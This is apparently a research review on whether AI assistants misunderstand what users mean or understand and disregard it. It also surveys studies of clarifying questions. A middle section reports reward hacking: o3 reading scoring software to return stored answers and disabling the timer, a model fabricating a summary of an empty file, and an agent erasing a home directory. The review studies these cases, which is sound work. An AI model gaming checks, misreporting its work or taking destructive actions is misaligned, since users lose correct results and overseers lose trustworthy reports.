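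People gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, so they weren't guessing. The researchers reported that agreement between people averaged only 50 percent, ranging from 33 to 62 percent. The agreement figures are hard to interpret. With two options, two people picked at random from a large group will match about half the time even if the group is evenly split, so a simple count of matching answers could not average as little as 33 percent.

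Analyzing each person's whole set of answers is more informative. Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that groups people who answer alike, allows for inconsistency within each person, and adds a group only when the data justify one. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They then applied a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. Two random people had a 14 to 70 percent chance of belonging to the same group for animals and a 13 to 33 percent chance for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people said whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, gave similar numbers of groups. People mostly agreed that seals are slippery but disagreed about whether they are graceful.

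People were largely unaware of these differences. At most levels of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds of others to agree with them. Most thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer. Someone who overestimates agreement this much has little reason to explain what they mean by "old".

But the term "variants" of a noun may overstate the confusion. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale can both pick out every penguin in a zoo. Their difference would matter only if one asked the other for something that depended on it, such as grouping similar animals together. Part of the disagreement in the second experiment may also have been about the adjectives, since people may differ on what "graceful" means rather than on what seals are like.

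### Talking successfully without agreeing

Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, argue that conversation can work without people having the same concepts. They adapt an example in which one person has only ever met tiny dogs and another has only ever met large working dogs. When the two talk about their own dogs, each understands the other well enough, though they picture very different animals. Kabbach and Herbelot call such concepts compatible, and think of communication as cooperating to avoid conflict rather than to maximise agreement.

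Their own evidence comes from computer models that represent a word's meaning by the words found near it in a body of text. Two models trained on different texts stood in for two people with different experience. The researchers "coordinated" the models by choosing which dimensions of each to use, so that the two matched more closely. They could often do this with dimensions that didn't correlate with each other, which they take to show that differences in experience can even help. They also found that a better match on a particular set of words did not reliably mean a better match overall. The models never held a conversation, so the results only suggest how coordination might work between people.

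The dog owners' conversation goes well because the dog's size doesn't matter to it. If one of them offers to look after the other's dog in a small flat, they will discover the difference when the dog arrives. A worker and an assistant could discuss tidying up just as smoothly while the worker meant the drafts and the assistant took it to mean the archive. Kabbach and Herbelot cite evidence that people often choose different words for the same computer command. In research on early interfaces that relied on typed verbs, people's agreement on the word for a given function was only 7 to 18 percent.

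### Why odd readings rarely cause trouble

Quine himself thought that a real linguist would settle on "rabbit" after a couple of checks, because the linguist expects people who live among rabbits to have a short word for them. Quine wrote that this expectation "counts overwhelmingly". Children seem to learn words with similar help. Developmental psychologists describe a whole-object assumption: a child who hears a new word while looking at a rabbit takes it to name the animal and not its ear. If speaker and listener share such biases, they never consider most of the million billion billion ways of sorting the folder.

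Language models learn from human writing, so they probably pick up many of the same expectations. But Rane and colleagues argue that people should demand stronger proof of shared concepts from a machine than from another person, because a machine lacks the body and much of the experience that people have in common. Shared biases are also little help in choosing among A, B and C, since a sensible person could mean any of the three by "old".

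Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, proposed that anyone interpreting a stranger has to follow a principle of charity and treat the speaker as a rational person whose beliefs mostly make sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of someone who calls emeralds blue. They may use "blue" to mean green, or they may use it normally and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought that no fact settles which reading is correct, but he didn't find this alarming. He compared the choice to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where either scale works if people stick to it.

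An assistant sometimes needs to know whether a worker is using a word differently or has a false belief. Suppose the worker describes a report as superseded, but the folder holds no later version. If the worker uses "superseded" to mean something else, the assistant should delete the report. If the worker wrongly believes that someone has saved a new version, the assistant should say so and keep the file. Asking whether there is a newer version will usually show which is the case. But an assistant that always looks for a sensible interpretation will find one among the readings it already has, even if the worker means something else, much as Bobu and colleagues' robot can mistake a missing goal for a slip of the hand.

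Perhaps the best reply is that understanding only has to be good enough for the purpose, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found with their tangram players. The worker wants the right files deleted and doesn't need the assistant to share a concept of "old" for every folder in the world. A finite number of answers can provide decent evidence that the assistant will delete the right files. Suppose it shows the worker 59 files picked at random, with its decision on each, and the worker agrees with all of them. If the assistant were wrong about at least 5 percent of the files in a large folder, the chance of this would be at most 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent. The test works whatever rule the assistant is following, but it assumes that the worker checks each decision properly.

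### Unfamiliar cases and high stakes

The test is much weaker evidence about a different folder. The 59 files might include no long-running projects, for example, while the next folder is full of them. Shared biases and charity also help least with unfamiliar cases, because they depend on the speaker wanting what people usually want.

Even in the tested folder, an error rate of 5 percent could mean 50 files out of 1,000, and one of them might be the only copy of a signed contract. In the arithmetic for reading C, the better choice depends heavily on L, the loss from deleting the wrong files. Asking and then acting on the answer is better than leaving the folder alone only when the probability of a reading that the assistant hasn't considered is below 9/(10 + L). When L is 40, as in the example, that limit is 18 percent. When L is 1,000, it is 0.9 percent, and it is hard to see how an assistant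 could be that sure it had considered every reading. When L is 4, because the files are easy to restore, the limit is 64 percent. A recycle bin therefore protects the worker against readings that no question has covered, provided the worker notices the mistake before somebody empties it.

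## The view that models already understand and the fault lies elsewhere

An assistant can also understand exactly what the worker meant and still delete the wrong files. Suppose its training rewarded it for the number of files it cleared. It might then delete the final reports even though it predicted that the worker would want to keep them, and explaining the word "old" again would not help.

Some people argue that capable language models must already have a usable grasp of what people mean, because they predict people's judgments well on a huge range of subjects. Yet some of these models act against a person's intention even though they can describe it correctly when asked. On this view, the cause must be what their training rewarded, and more dialogue would only repeat information they already have.

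### Genies that know but don't care

The argument began as a warning about hypothetical machines. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a device that grants wishes exactly as specified. Someone whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the device may throw her out instead of carrying her to safety. A common response was that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also know what people meant. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied in 2013 that such a machine would know what people meant but not care.

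*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, another post from that debate, describes a superintelligent AI with the goal "make humans happy" that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. It understands their protests and that its programmers now see the goal as a mistake. It carries on because they programmed it to pursue the goal, not to do what they wanted. The fault is in the formal goal, which the AI follows exactly.

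Ten years later, people could ask a language model what they meant and get a sensible answer. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought this should change some minds. The essay separates three things an AI might do: understand human values, in the sense of having the knowledge somewhere inside it; reliably tell people whether any outcome they describe is good or bad, which would give programmers a function they could use; or care about good outcomes and act to bring them about. Barnett argued that GPT-4 was close to doing the second, with judgment approaching an average person's, and that MIRI's writers had expected this to be hard. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares had called the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* a fairly realistic depiction of AI. The broom floods a room because it takes an order to fill a cauldron too literally, and Barnett didn't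 expect language models to fail like that.

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it prefers, and that the complexity of human wishes makes this harder because there is more to get right. Others argued about whether anyone could use a model's answers to steer a more powerful system. One objection was that a short piece of code could ask GPT-4 what is good, but an equally short piece could dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up. A commenter answered that a person would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its reasoning. Vojta Kovarik thought current models did care about people's preferences, but considered it an open question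 whether they would still do so under much stronger pressure to achieve a goal.

Barnett and the critics agree that models can predict what people want, but disagree about how much that ability determines what they will do. Barnett's evidence was that GPT-4 generally did what its users intended. Since then, developers have put far more effort into training models to score highly on tasks that a program can check, and many of the counterexamples come from models trained that way.

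### Do models share human concepts?

Researchers have tested the first premise directly, though mostly with simple nouns. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used experiments from the 1970s in which people rated how typical each of 1,049 items, in 34 categories, was of its category. (A robin is a very typical bird and a penguin is not.) They compared the results with the embeddings of more than 40 language models. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, and words that the model treats alike have similar lists.

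A standard program sorted each model's embeddings into groups. At the models' best layer, these groups matched human categories with a score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models did much worse on typicality. A model that represented birds as people do would place "robin" closer to "bird" than it places "penguin". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

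Du, Fu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). They gave GPT-3.5 written descriptions of three objects, gave Google's Gemini Pro Vision pictures, and asked each model which object was the odd one out. They collected about 4.7 million answers per model, covering 1,854 objects, and had a similar number of answers from people.

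From each model's answers, the researchers worked out 66 dimensions along which it seemed to compare objects. Using these dimensions, they could put 83 percent of objects in the right category for GPT-3.5 and 78 percent for Gemini, compared with 87 percent using dimensions from people's answers. People and models both relied on whether something was an animal or a food. People also had separate dimensions for white, red or tubular things, while the models had narrower categories such as headwear and frozen treats.

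Both studies found that models draw the boundaries between everyday categories much as people do, but their findings conflict on how closely the finer structure matches. Part of the conflict may come from whether similarities are based on a model's answers or calculated from its internal numbers. Du and colleagues tried both methods on two open models. For Qwen2-VL, which handles images, the similarities based on answers correlated with people's at 0.70, and those based on internal numbers at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49, so the method made almost no difference. The studies also measured different things. A model can rate a robin as more similar to a penguin than to a lamp without ranking the two birds by how typical they are.

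The missing colours and shapes fit a result from Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025). *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 concepts and found that text alone conveyed the aspects of a concept that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do. Pictures don't entirely solve this, since Google DeepMind (2025) found important differences between how vision systems and people organise what they see. However, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations learned only from predicting text matched people's judgments well and aligned closely with brain activity.

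These results are decent evidence that models have a usable grasp of ordinary concepts, and they probably understate what current models can do. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and Shani and colleagues could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because they had no access to the embeddings. But matching people on birds and furniture is weak evidence that models understand "fair" or "superseded". Those who want concepts aligned before values expect models to misunderstand concepts like these.

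Most of these comparisons also use pooled human answers, but the worker is one person. Marti and colleagues found that people differ even over common nouns, so a model could match the average perfectly and still misunderstand the worker. An assistant that knows every ordinary sense of "old" still needs context or a clarifying question to tell which one the worker means.

### When a model says the user would object

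The evidence for the other premise comes largely from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the people who set the task didn't want. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR describes several cases from its tests of AI models. In one, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's program searched the scoring software for that answer and returned it, and also stopped the software from measuring the real running time. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

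METR contrasts this with older cases, such as a program that learned to exploit the scoring in a boat-racing game without understanding what the objects on the screen stood for. That program couldn't have known what its designers wanted, whereas o3 could describe it. Yet in another task, telling o3 to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a separate test of five models, also found that o3 was the most prone to such behaviour, often when told not to.

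METR found reward hacking in only 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring program there. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating *was* what the user wanted. Those cases look more like misunderstanding, and a conversation might have helped.

More recent models do it too. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings, five of which didn't involve programming, and every leading model they tested gamed most of them at least some of the time. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, found that one file was empty, read the scoring program, and made up a summary in the format the program would accept. The researchers also compared four pairs of open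 models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model in each pair gamed its tasks 32 to 170 percent more often.

Their results are more encouraging about instructions than METR's. Forbidding the specific trick reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed the task anyway. In a setting where models could log invalid sales to reach a quota, forbidding this brought the rate close to zero, though the approach helped less with programming. In the task with the empty file, telling models to skip anything they couldn't do cut the rate to below 3 percent for all but Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent. So some of what looked like disregard may have occurred because nobody had told the models that a gap was acceptable. But a user would have to know about a trick to forbid it, and as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note, people outside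 a test usually won't.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let the model return an object that registers as equal to anything the tests compare it with. At intervals during training, the researchers examined how the model reasoned about the same collection of cheating solutions. At step 40, it treated 82 percent of them as correct and identified 11 percent as wrong. By step 200, it treated 14 percent as correct and identified 74 percent as wrong. An early version of the model could therefore submit a cheating program because it mistook it for a real solution, while a late version could submit the same program despite recognising that it wasn't one.

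Around step 180, the researchers gave copies of the model different rewards. With complete tests, which the cheating solutions failed, the share of solutions that cheated fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent. The model's ability to recognise and explain the cheats hardly changed. When the flawed tests came back 80 steps later, cheating returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. This strongly supports the claim that the reward was at fault, at least in programming, because the behaviour changed with the reward while the understanding stayed much the same.

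A correct answer to a question is weaker evidence of prior understanding than it seems. The question may prompt a judgment that played no part in the model's planning, much as "are you sure?" can make a person notice a mistake. Beigi and colleagues found that about a third of the understanding of loopholes that their questions brought out did not appear in the model's written reasoning. Either the model had used that understanding without writing it down, or the questions had produced it. A further experiment suggests that the model had used it to exploit the loopholes. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals that went with this understanding, the cheating rate fell by 26 percentage points.

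### A test for misunderstanding and disregard

When an assistant deletes an archive that a worker wanted to keep, it may have misunderstood the worker and wrongly expected approval, or it may have correctly expected an objection and disregarded it. To find out which, a tester can have the assistant list the deletions it plans to make in a copy of the worker's folder and predict whether the worker would approve each one. The worker then judges the same list without seeing the predictions, and the assistant carries on without seeing the worker's judgments.

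| Assistant predicts | Worker's verdict | Does it delete the file? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Objection | Yes | Misunderstanding |
| Objection | Objection | Yes | Disregard |
| Objection | Objection | No | None |
| Objection | Approval | No | Misunderstanding, on the cautious side |

The results also show how much a conversation could achieve. Suppose the worker objects to n of the planned deletions. The assistant predicts a share k of those objections, and overrides a share d of the ones it predicts. If it always goes ahead when it expects approval, then:

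wrong deletions = n × [1 − k(1 − d)]

Suppose the worker objects to 20 deletions, and the assistant predicts 12 of the objections (k = 0.6) and overrides 9 of those (d = 0.75). It makes 17 wrong deletions, 8 from misunderstanding and 9 from disregard. A perfect conversation would raise k to 1, but the assistant would presumably override three quarters of the newly predicted objections too, leaving 15 wrong deletions. Talking to a model that disregards people can therefore prevent fewer errors than its misunderstandings cause. Training that reduced d to zero without improving the assistant's understanding would leave 8. Eliminating all 17 would require both.

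The test's list should include many deletions that the worker would approve. Otherwise, an assistant that predicts objections to everything will seem to understand the worker. Questioning a model can change what it does next, so it is better to question a second copy of the assistant that has the same information and let the first act undisturbed. Someone also has to compare the plan with what happened. The agent that tried to delete a file named "~" and erased a home directory may well have correctly predicted the user's verdict on its plan. If the worker changes their mind when asked again, the assistant had no settled verdict to predict.

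A harder problem is that the assistant may not report what it really expects, especially if training has rewarded it for seeming obedient. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one way to reduce this problem. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, then writes a separate report listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and whether it followed each one. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affects the reward for the answer. Averaged across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction without admitting it in 4.4 percent of cases.

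In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that models are more likely to leave a violation out of a confession when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose. A violation that a model doesn't admit is therefore some evidence that it misunderstood. But a model that does admit one hasn't necessarily disregarded the instruction, because it may have been unable to follow it. In one example, a model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It found the counting difficult and labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" whether or not the numbers were right, then later admitted that it had not complied. Unlike a prediction, a confession also comes after the event, which is too late for the archive.

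Researchers can also observe what a model does instead of relying on its reports. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trains a model on information that automatic graders prefer double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and then observes which kind it uses. If the model has learned both preferences and follows the graders', it hasn't misunderstood the leadership. The method works only if the model believes the information. The researchers searched about 26,000 samples from a model prone to reward hacking and found one in which it considered that the information might be false.

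In an office, many predictions would be less certain than the ones in the table. An assistant might put the chance that a worker would object at 50 percent and delete the file anyway. Its fault would be failing to ask when it had good reason to, rather than misreading the worker or overriding a wish it was sure about.

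## Whether models ask when they are unsure what is meant

An assistant that can't tell whether the worker would object to a deletion could ask. How often models do this depends on the model, the software it runs in and the kind of ambiguity. In recent studies, the rate ranged from under 1 percent of ambiguous questions to nearly half of an agent's runs.

### Who does the clarifying in real conversations

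*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared people's conversations with AI models to MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. The AI conversations came from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, where people used OpenAI's models for free in exchange for sharing their logs. GPT-4o-mini labelled each message by whether it clarified something, followed up or corrected a misunderstanding, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own.

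Users clarified in 6 percent of their messages to models, and models clarified in 2 percent of their replies, so the paper describes models as three times less likely than humans to start a clarification. But this compares human users with model assistants. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified only 2 percent of the time, so the comparison doesn't show that models ask less than a human assistant would.

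Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their messages to models, compared with 3 percent of their messages to human assistants. Models gave much more than the user had asked for in 45 percent of replies, compared with 5 percent for human assistants. Differences between the tasks may explain part of these gaps.

Users were more likely to correct or restate something if they had just done so. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message would correct or restate something was 12 percent at the start of a conversation and 30 percent if the user's previous message had done so. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 8 to 32 percent. This doesn't prove that one misunderstanding causes the next, since a task the model can't do would also produce a string of corrections.

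Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from the opening message alone how the user would continue, and kept the messages where its prediction was confident and correct. Some messages, such as a piece of code with no request attached, clearly needed a clarifying question. Existing models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a suitable question only about 2 percent of the time when the user's later behaviour suggested one was needed. They correctly went ahead without asking 96 percent of the time when no question was needed.

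A small Llama model scored 54 percent overall when it was given the predictor's output on which messages called for a question, while models without this help averaged 23 percent. The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the predictor is only slightly better than chance on WildChat as a whole, and the researchers had used predictors of the same kind to choose the test messages.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

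A model that answers an ambiguous question may have missed the ambiguity, or it may be able to recognise it and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to tell these apart using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models answered each question and, in a separate test, judged whether it was ambiguous. These are the results for four of them:

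| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked when given documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

None of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. Eight asked less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a passage as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether it still has several.

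The word "knowing" in the title overstates how well the models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o recognised most of the ambiguous questions, but it also called 62 percent of the clear ones ambiguous, so if it asked whenever it saw an ambiguity, it would tire users with unnecessary questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. The instructions also told the models to answer the question directly, which probably discouraged them from asking.

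Most of these models are now several generations old. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), published in November, tested five newer models and found much higher rates. When researchers removed the detail that showed what a question referred to, the models asked for clarification or refused to answer 33.7 percent of the time, with little difference between them, and answered the other two thirds. They answered 98.3 percent of the complete questions. The two studies are too different to show how much models have improved, because a question missing that detail is more obviously incomplete than "Who played Annie?"

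### Ambiguous for one model and clear for another

Both studies treat ambiguity as a property of the question. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue that ambiguity also depends on the model's knowledge. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model has a reason to ask which film the user means only if it has learned about both.

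They call the full set of valid answers W and the part of it that a particular model can supply M. In the example, W always contains two names, but M may contain two, one or none. The size of M determines what the model should do:

| Valid answers the model can supply | Best response |
|---|---|
| None | Decline to answer |
| One | Answer |
| Two or more | Ask which is meant |

To estimate M, their method prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each candidate, the model writes a more specific question whose answer should be that candidate, such as one that names the 1967 film. It then answers the new question several times. If it reliably gives the same name, the method keeps that answer.

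The researchers tested four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5. Larger models could generally give more of the valid answers, but even the best fell well short of giving them all. The method recovered M most accurately in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and was the best overall at choosing whether to answer, ask or decline. Just telling the models to follow the rule in the table gave little consistent improvement.

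Some of the models that answered "Who played Annie?" may have known only one cast, so the low rates of asking don't necessarily show that models ignored an ambiguity they could see. But the rule doesn't help the user much in that case. Someone who wants to know about the 1967 film will get a confident answer about the 2016 one, just as the worker who means closed projects gets no help from an assistant that has thought only of drafts and dates. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M also leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer. A model may know that there are two films without knowing who was in the older one, and it could still usefully ask which film the user means.

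### What prompts a coding agent to ask

Agents that act on files face the same choice with more at stake. In the July 2026 study of routine software operations, Ji and colleagues recorded how often each agent asked a question instead of acting. The percentages here are of all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing:

| Software | Model | Asked a question | Changed the wrong thing or went too far |
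|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 27.9% |
| Codex | Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode | Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 46.3% |

The agents asked more often as it became less clear which object an instruction referred to. Vagueness about the intended action had a less regular effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked a question in 30 percent of runs with the clearest wording, 63 percent at the third of four levels of vagueness, and 50 percent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues think the effects differ because an agent that doesn't know which branch to delete can list the branches and ask, whereas a vague purpose gives it nothing specific to ask about.

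The agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would affect only a small, contained area, and in 64.0 percent when it could damage a shared or live system. The people in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, leaned slightly towards asking when more was at stake.

Coding agents can find many of the gaps if told to look. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three versions of each of 750 programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. They told eleven coding agents to ask about anything unclear. The questions in the agents' first replies covered 77 to 87 percent of the main points they needed to settle. Vague terms such as "fast" and "clean up" caused the most difficulty, perhaps because, like "superseded", they seem clear.

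How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. They still consider the tendency to ask mainly a property of the model, but *AM-Bench* paired each of five models with each of four software frameworks and found that the rate of clarification requests varied more between frameworks than between models. *AM-Bench* provides the better comparison because Ji and colleagues tried only two of their models in more than one framework. A developer may therefore be able to change how often an agent asks without retraining it.

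### Knowing when to stop

One clarifying question is often not enough, and a user's reply may be as unclear as the request. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short dialogues with six types of simulated user. When asked to clarify an ambiguous request, each type responded differently, by answering precisely, staying vague, changing the subject, contradicting themselves, giving false information or refusing to explain. The model then had to decide whether to ask again or answer the request. The right choice was generally to answer users who replied precisely or refused to explain, and to ask the other four types again.

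The paper mainly concludes that models tend to answer too soon. This is clearly true of Qwen-2.5-7B, which made the right choice in 97 percent of cases with precise users but only 37 percent with vague ones. Several others kept asking for too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 95 percent of the time with vague users but only 37 percent with precise ones, so it often kept asking after it had what it needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right with only 15 percent of the users who refused to explain.

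The paper also reports that models get worse as a dialogue goes on. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 87 percent on the first turn to 21 percent on the third. But three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better on the third turn than on the second. These three probably improved because only the four difficult types of user had a third turn, which favoured models that tend to ask questions.

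Luo and colleagues improved two small models without retraining them by splitting the decision into steps. The model extracts what the user has said, guesses the type of user, tracks which details are still missing or contradictory, and then decides. Average accuracy rose from 71 to 88 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58 to 88 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B, though Qwen became less accurate with precise users. Guessing the type of user probably works better here than it would elsewhere, because the simulated users came from the same six types that the method chooses from.

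Agents that write database queries also stop asking questions too early. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tried to fix this by requiring a fixed number of questions. When agents had to ask two, most of the questions addressed a real ambiguity. Requiring ten uncovered more of the ambiguities, but nearly half the questions wasted the user's time. An average of 4.8 addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 were about unimportant details, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer.

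### Does training on single replies explain the reluctance?

A common explanation, which Laidlaw and colleagues also gave, is that reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards one reply at a time. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that the best-looking reply at each turn may not lead to the best conversation. For example, a model helping with an article might write a good introduction and a good conclusion that don't fit together, instead of asking whether to keep the same tone throughout.

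*CollabLLM* comes closest to a test by comparing different rewards for the same model on a document-writing task. Some rewards scored only the immediate reply. Others scored how the conversation turned out after up to three more simulated turns. Looking ahead led to better documents, less text to read and more interactive conversations. One of the immediate rewards used the same measures of success, length and interactivity, so the improvement over it came from looking ahead.

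That is fairly good evidence that a longer-sighted reward helps, but it doesn't show that short-sighted rewards made models reluctant to ask questions. None of these studies tested this directly by counting a model's questions before and after its developers trained it on ratings of single replies. Shaikh and colleagues suggest a different possible cause. They point out that models tend to follow instructions even before anyone trains them to, probably because their training text includes so many examples of people doing so. In that case, rewarding single replies may only fail to correct an existing habit.

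Reward can't explain all the variation either. Codex-5.1-mini had the same training in both frameworks but asked three times as often in one as in the other. In OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 percent of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 2 percent. If both developers rewarded single replies, something else in the training must differ greatly.

### Rewarding questions that help

Telling a model to ask more questions is the easiest remedy, but it works poorly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Newer training methods try to reward questions based on what they lead to.

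*CollabLLM* scores each reply by simulating the next few turns many times and averaging the reward for the whole conversation, R\*:

R\* = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

GPT-4o-mini simulates the user, and another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. Length covers everything the user has to read and write, and λ sets how heavily it counts. A needless question adds to the length without improving the result, so it usually lowers the reward. The interactivity rating may have the opposite effect, since the rating model could score a conversation as engaging because it is full of questions.

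Training a small Llama model this way raised its interactivity score on document writing from 46 to 92 out of 100. The original model scored 62 when prompted to ask questions. The trained model also produced about a fifth less text per conversation than the original. The interactivity score was part of the training reward, so the study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant is more informative. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time.

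A conversation can go well after a useless question, however, and the reward would still give the question some credit. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, avoid this by comparing what happens with and without the question. They start from the same point in a conversation, with the same simulated user, and run it forward several times each way. The value of asking about a detail z after a conversation h is

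g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Q is the average result when the agent first asks about z, and V is the average result when it carries on as normal. Suppose the office assistant deletes the right files in nine of ten runs when it first asks about the date, and in six of ten when it carries on as normal. The question is then worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the assistant later learns to check the dates itself and gets nine of ten right without asking, the question is worth 0. Huang and colleagues therefore keep measuring these values as the agent improves.

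A separate, smaller program learns to predict g, and the agent asks the most valuable question only if the predicted g is above zero. Like the value-of-information rule, this excludes questions that wouldn't change what the agent does, such as which airline a traveller prefers when both available flights are with the same airline.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way, and it had the highest average score in all ten of their test settings. One of these measured directly whether the model asked about incomplete instructions and went ahead with complete ones. The trained model made the right choice 84 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent before training and 77 percent for the best alternative. On another set of requests with missing information, however, it asked about all the necessary points in only 35 percent of cases.

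The agent did worse in all six settings where the researchers replaced the predicted value with a measure of how informative an answer would be. Its scores also fell by 1 to 7 points when they kept the original predictions while the agent went on learning. But the method needs to replay a conversation from the same point many times, which is hard to do with real people. It also chooses from a list of questions generated by a fixed procedure, so it can't ask about a detail that none of those questions covers.

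Li, Wu and Meng reward a model separately for what it asks and for deciding to ask. The model gets a larger reward for a question if the user's reply raises the probability that a second, fixed model gives to the correct answer. At the end, the model gains or loses reward depending on whether the original request was labeled "ambiguous", which teaches it not to ask when the request was clear. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat the strongest earlier method on three sets of questions. Because the labels don't depend on what the model knows, Tang and colleagues' argument implies that they will sometimes teach a model to ask when it has only one answer to offer.

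All of these methods train on simulated users, but *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* gives some reason to think that what models learn this way carries over to real people. Its method starts with a complete description of what someone wants, removes some of the details and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request. It then rewards the model for how much its questions improve the final result within a limited exchange. The paper reports that what the model learned transferred effectively to real users.

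### When an agent asks permission

Developers can also make an agent stop and ask, regardless of what the model has learned. Claude Code, for example, can ask the user to approve each command before it runs. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that users approve 93 percent of these requests, and that it introduced a mode with fewer interruptions partly because the requests cause fatigue. The interruptions could still easily be worthwhile if people read the requests and the 7 percent they don't approve include mistakes as serious as deleting an archive.

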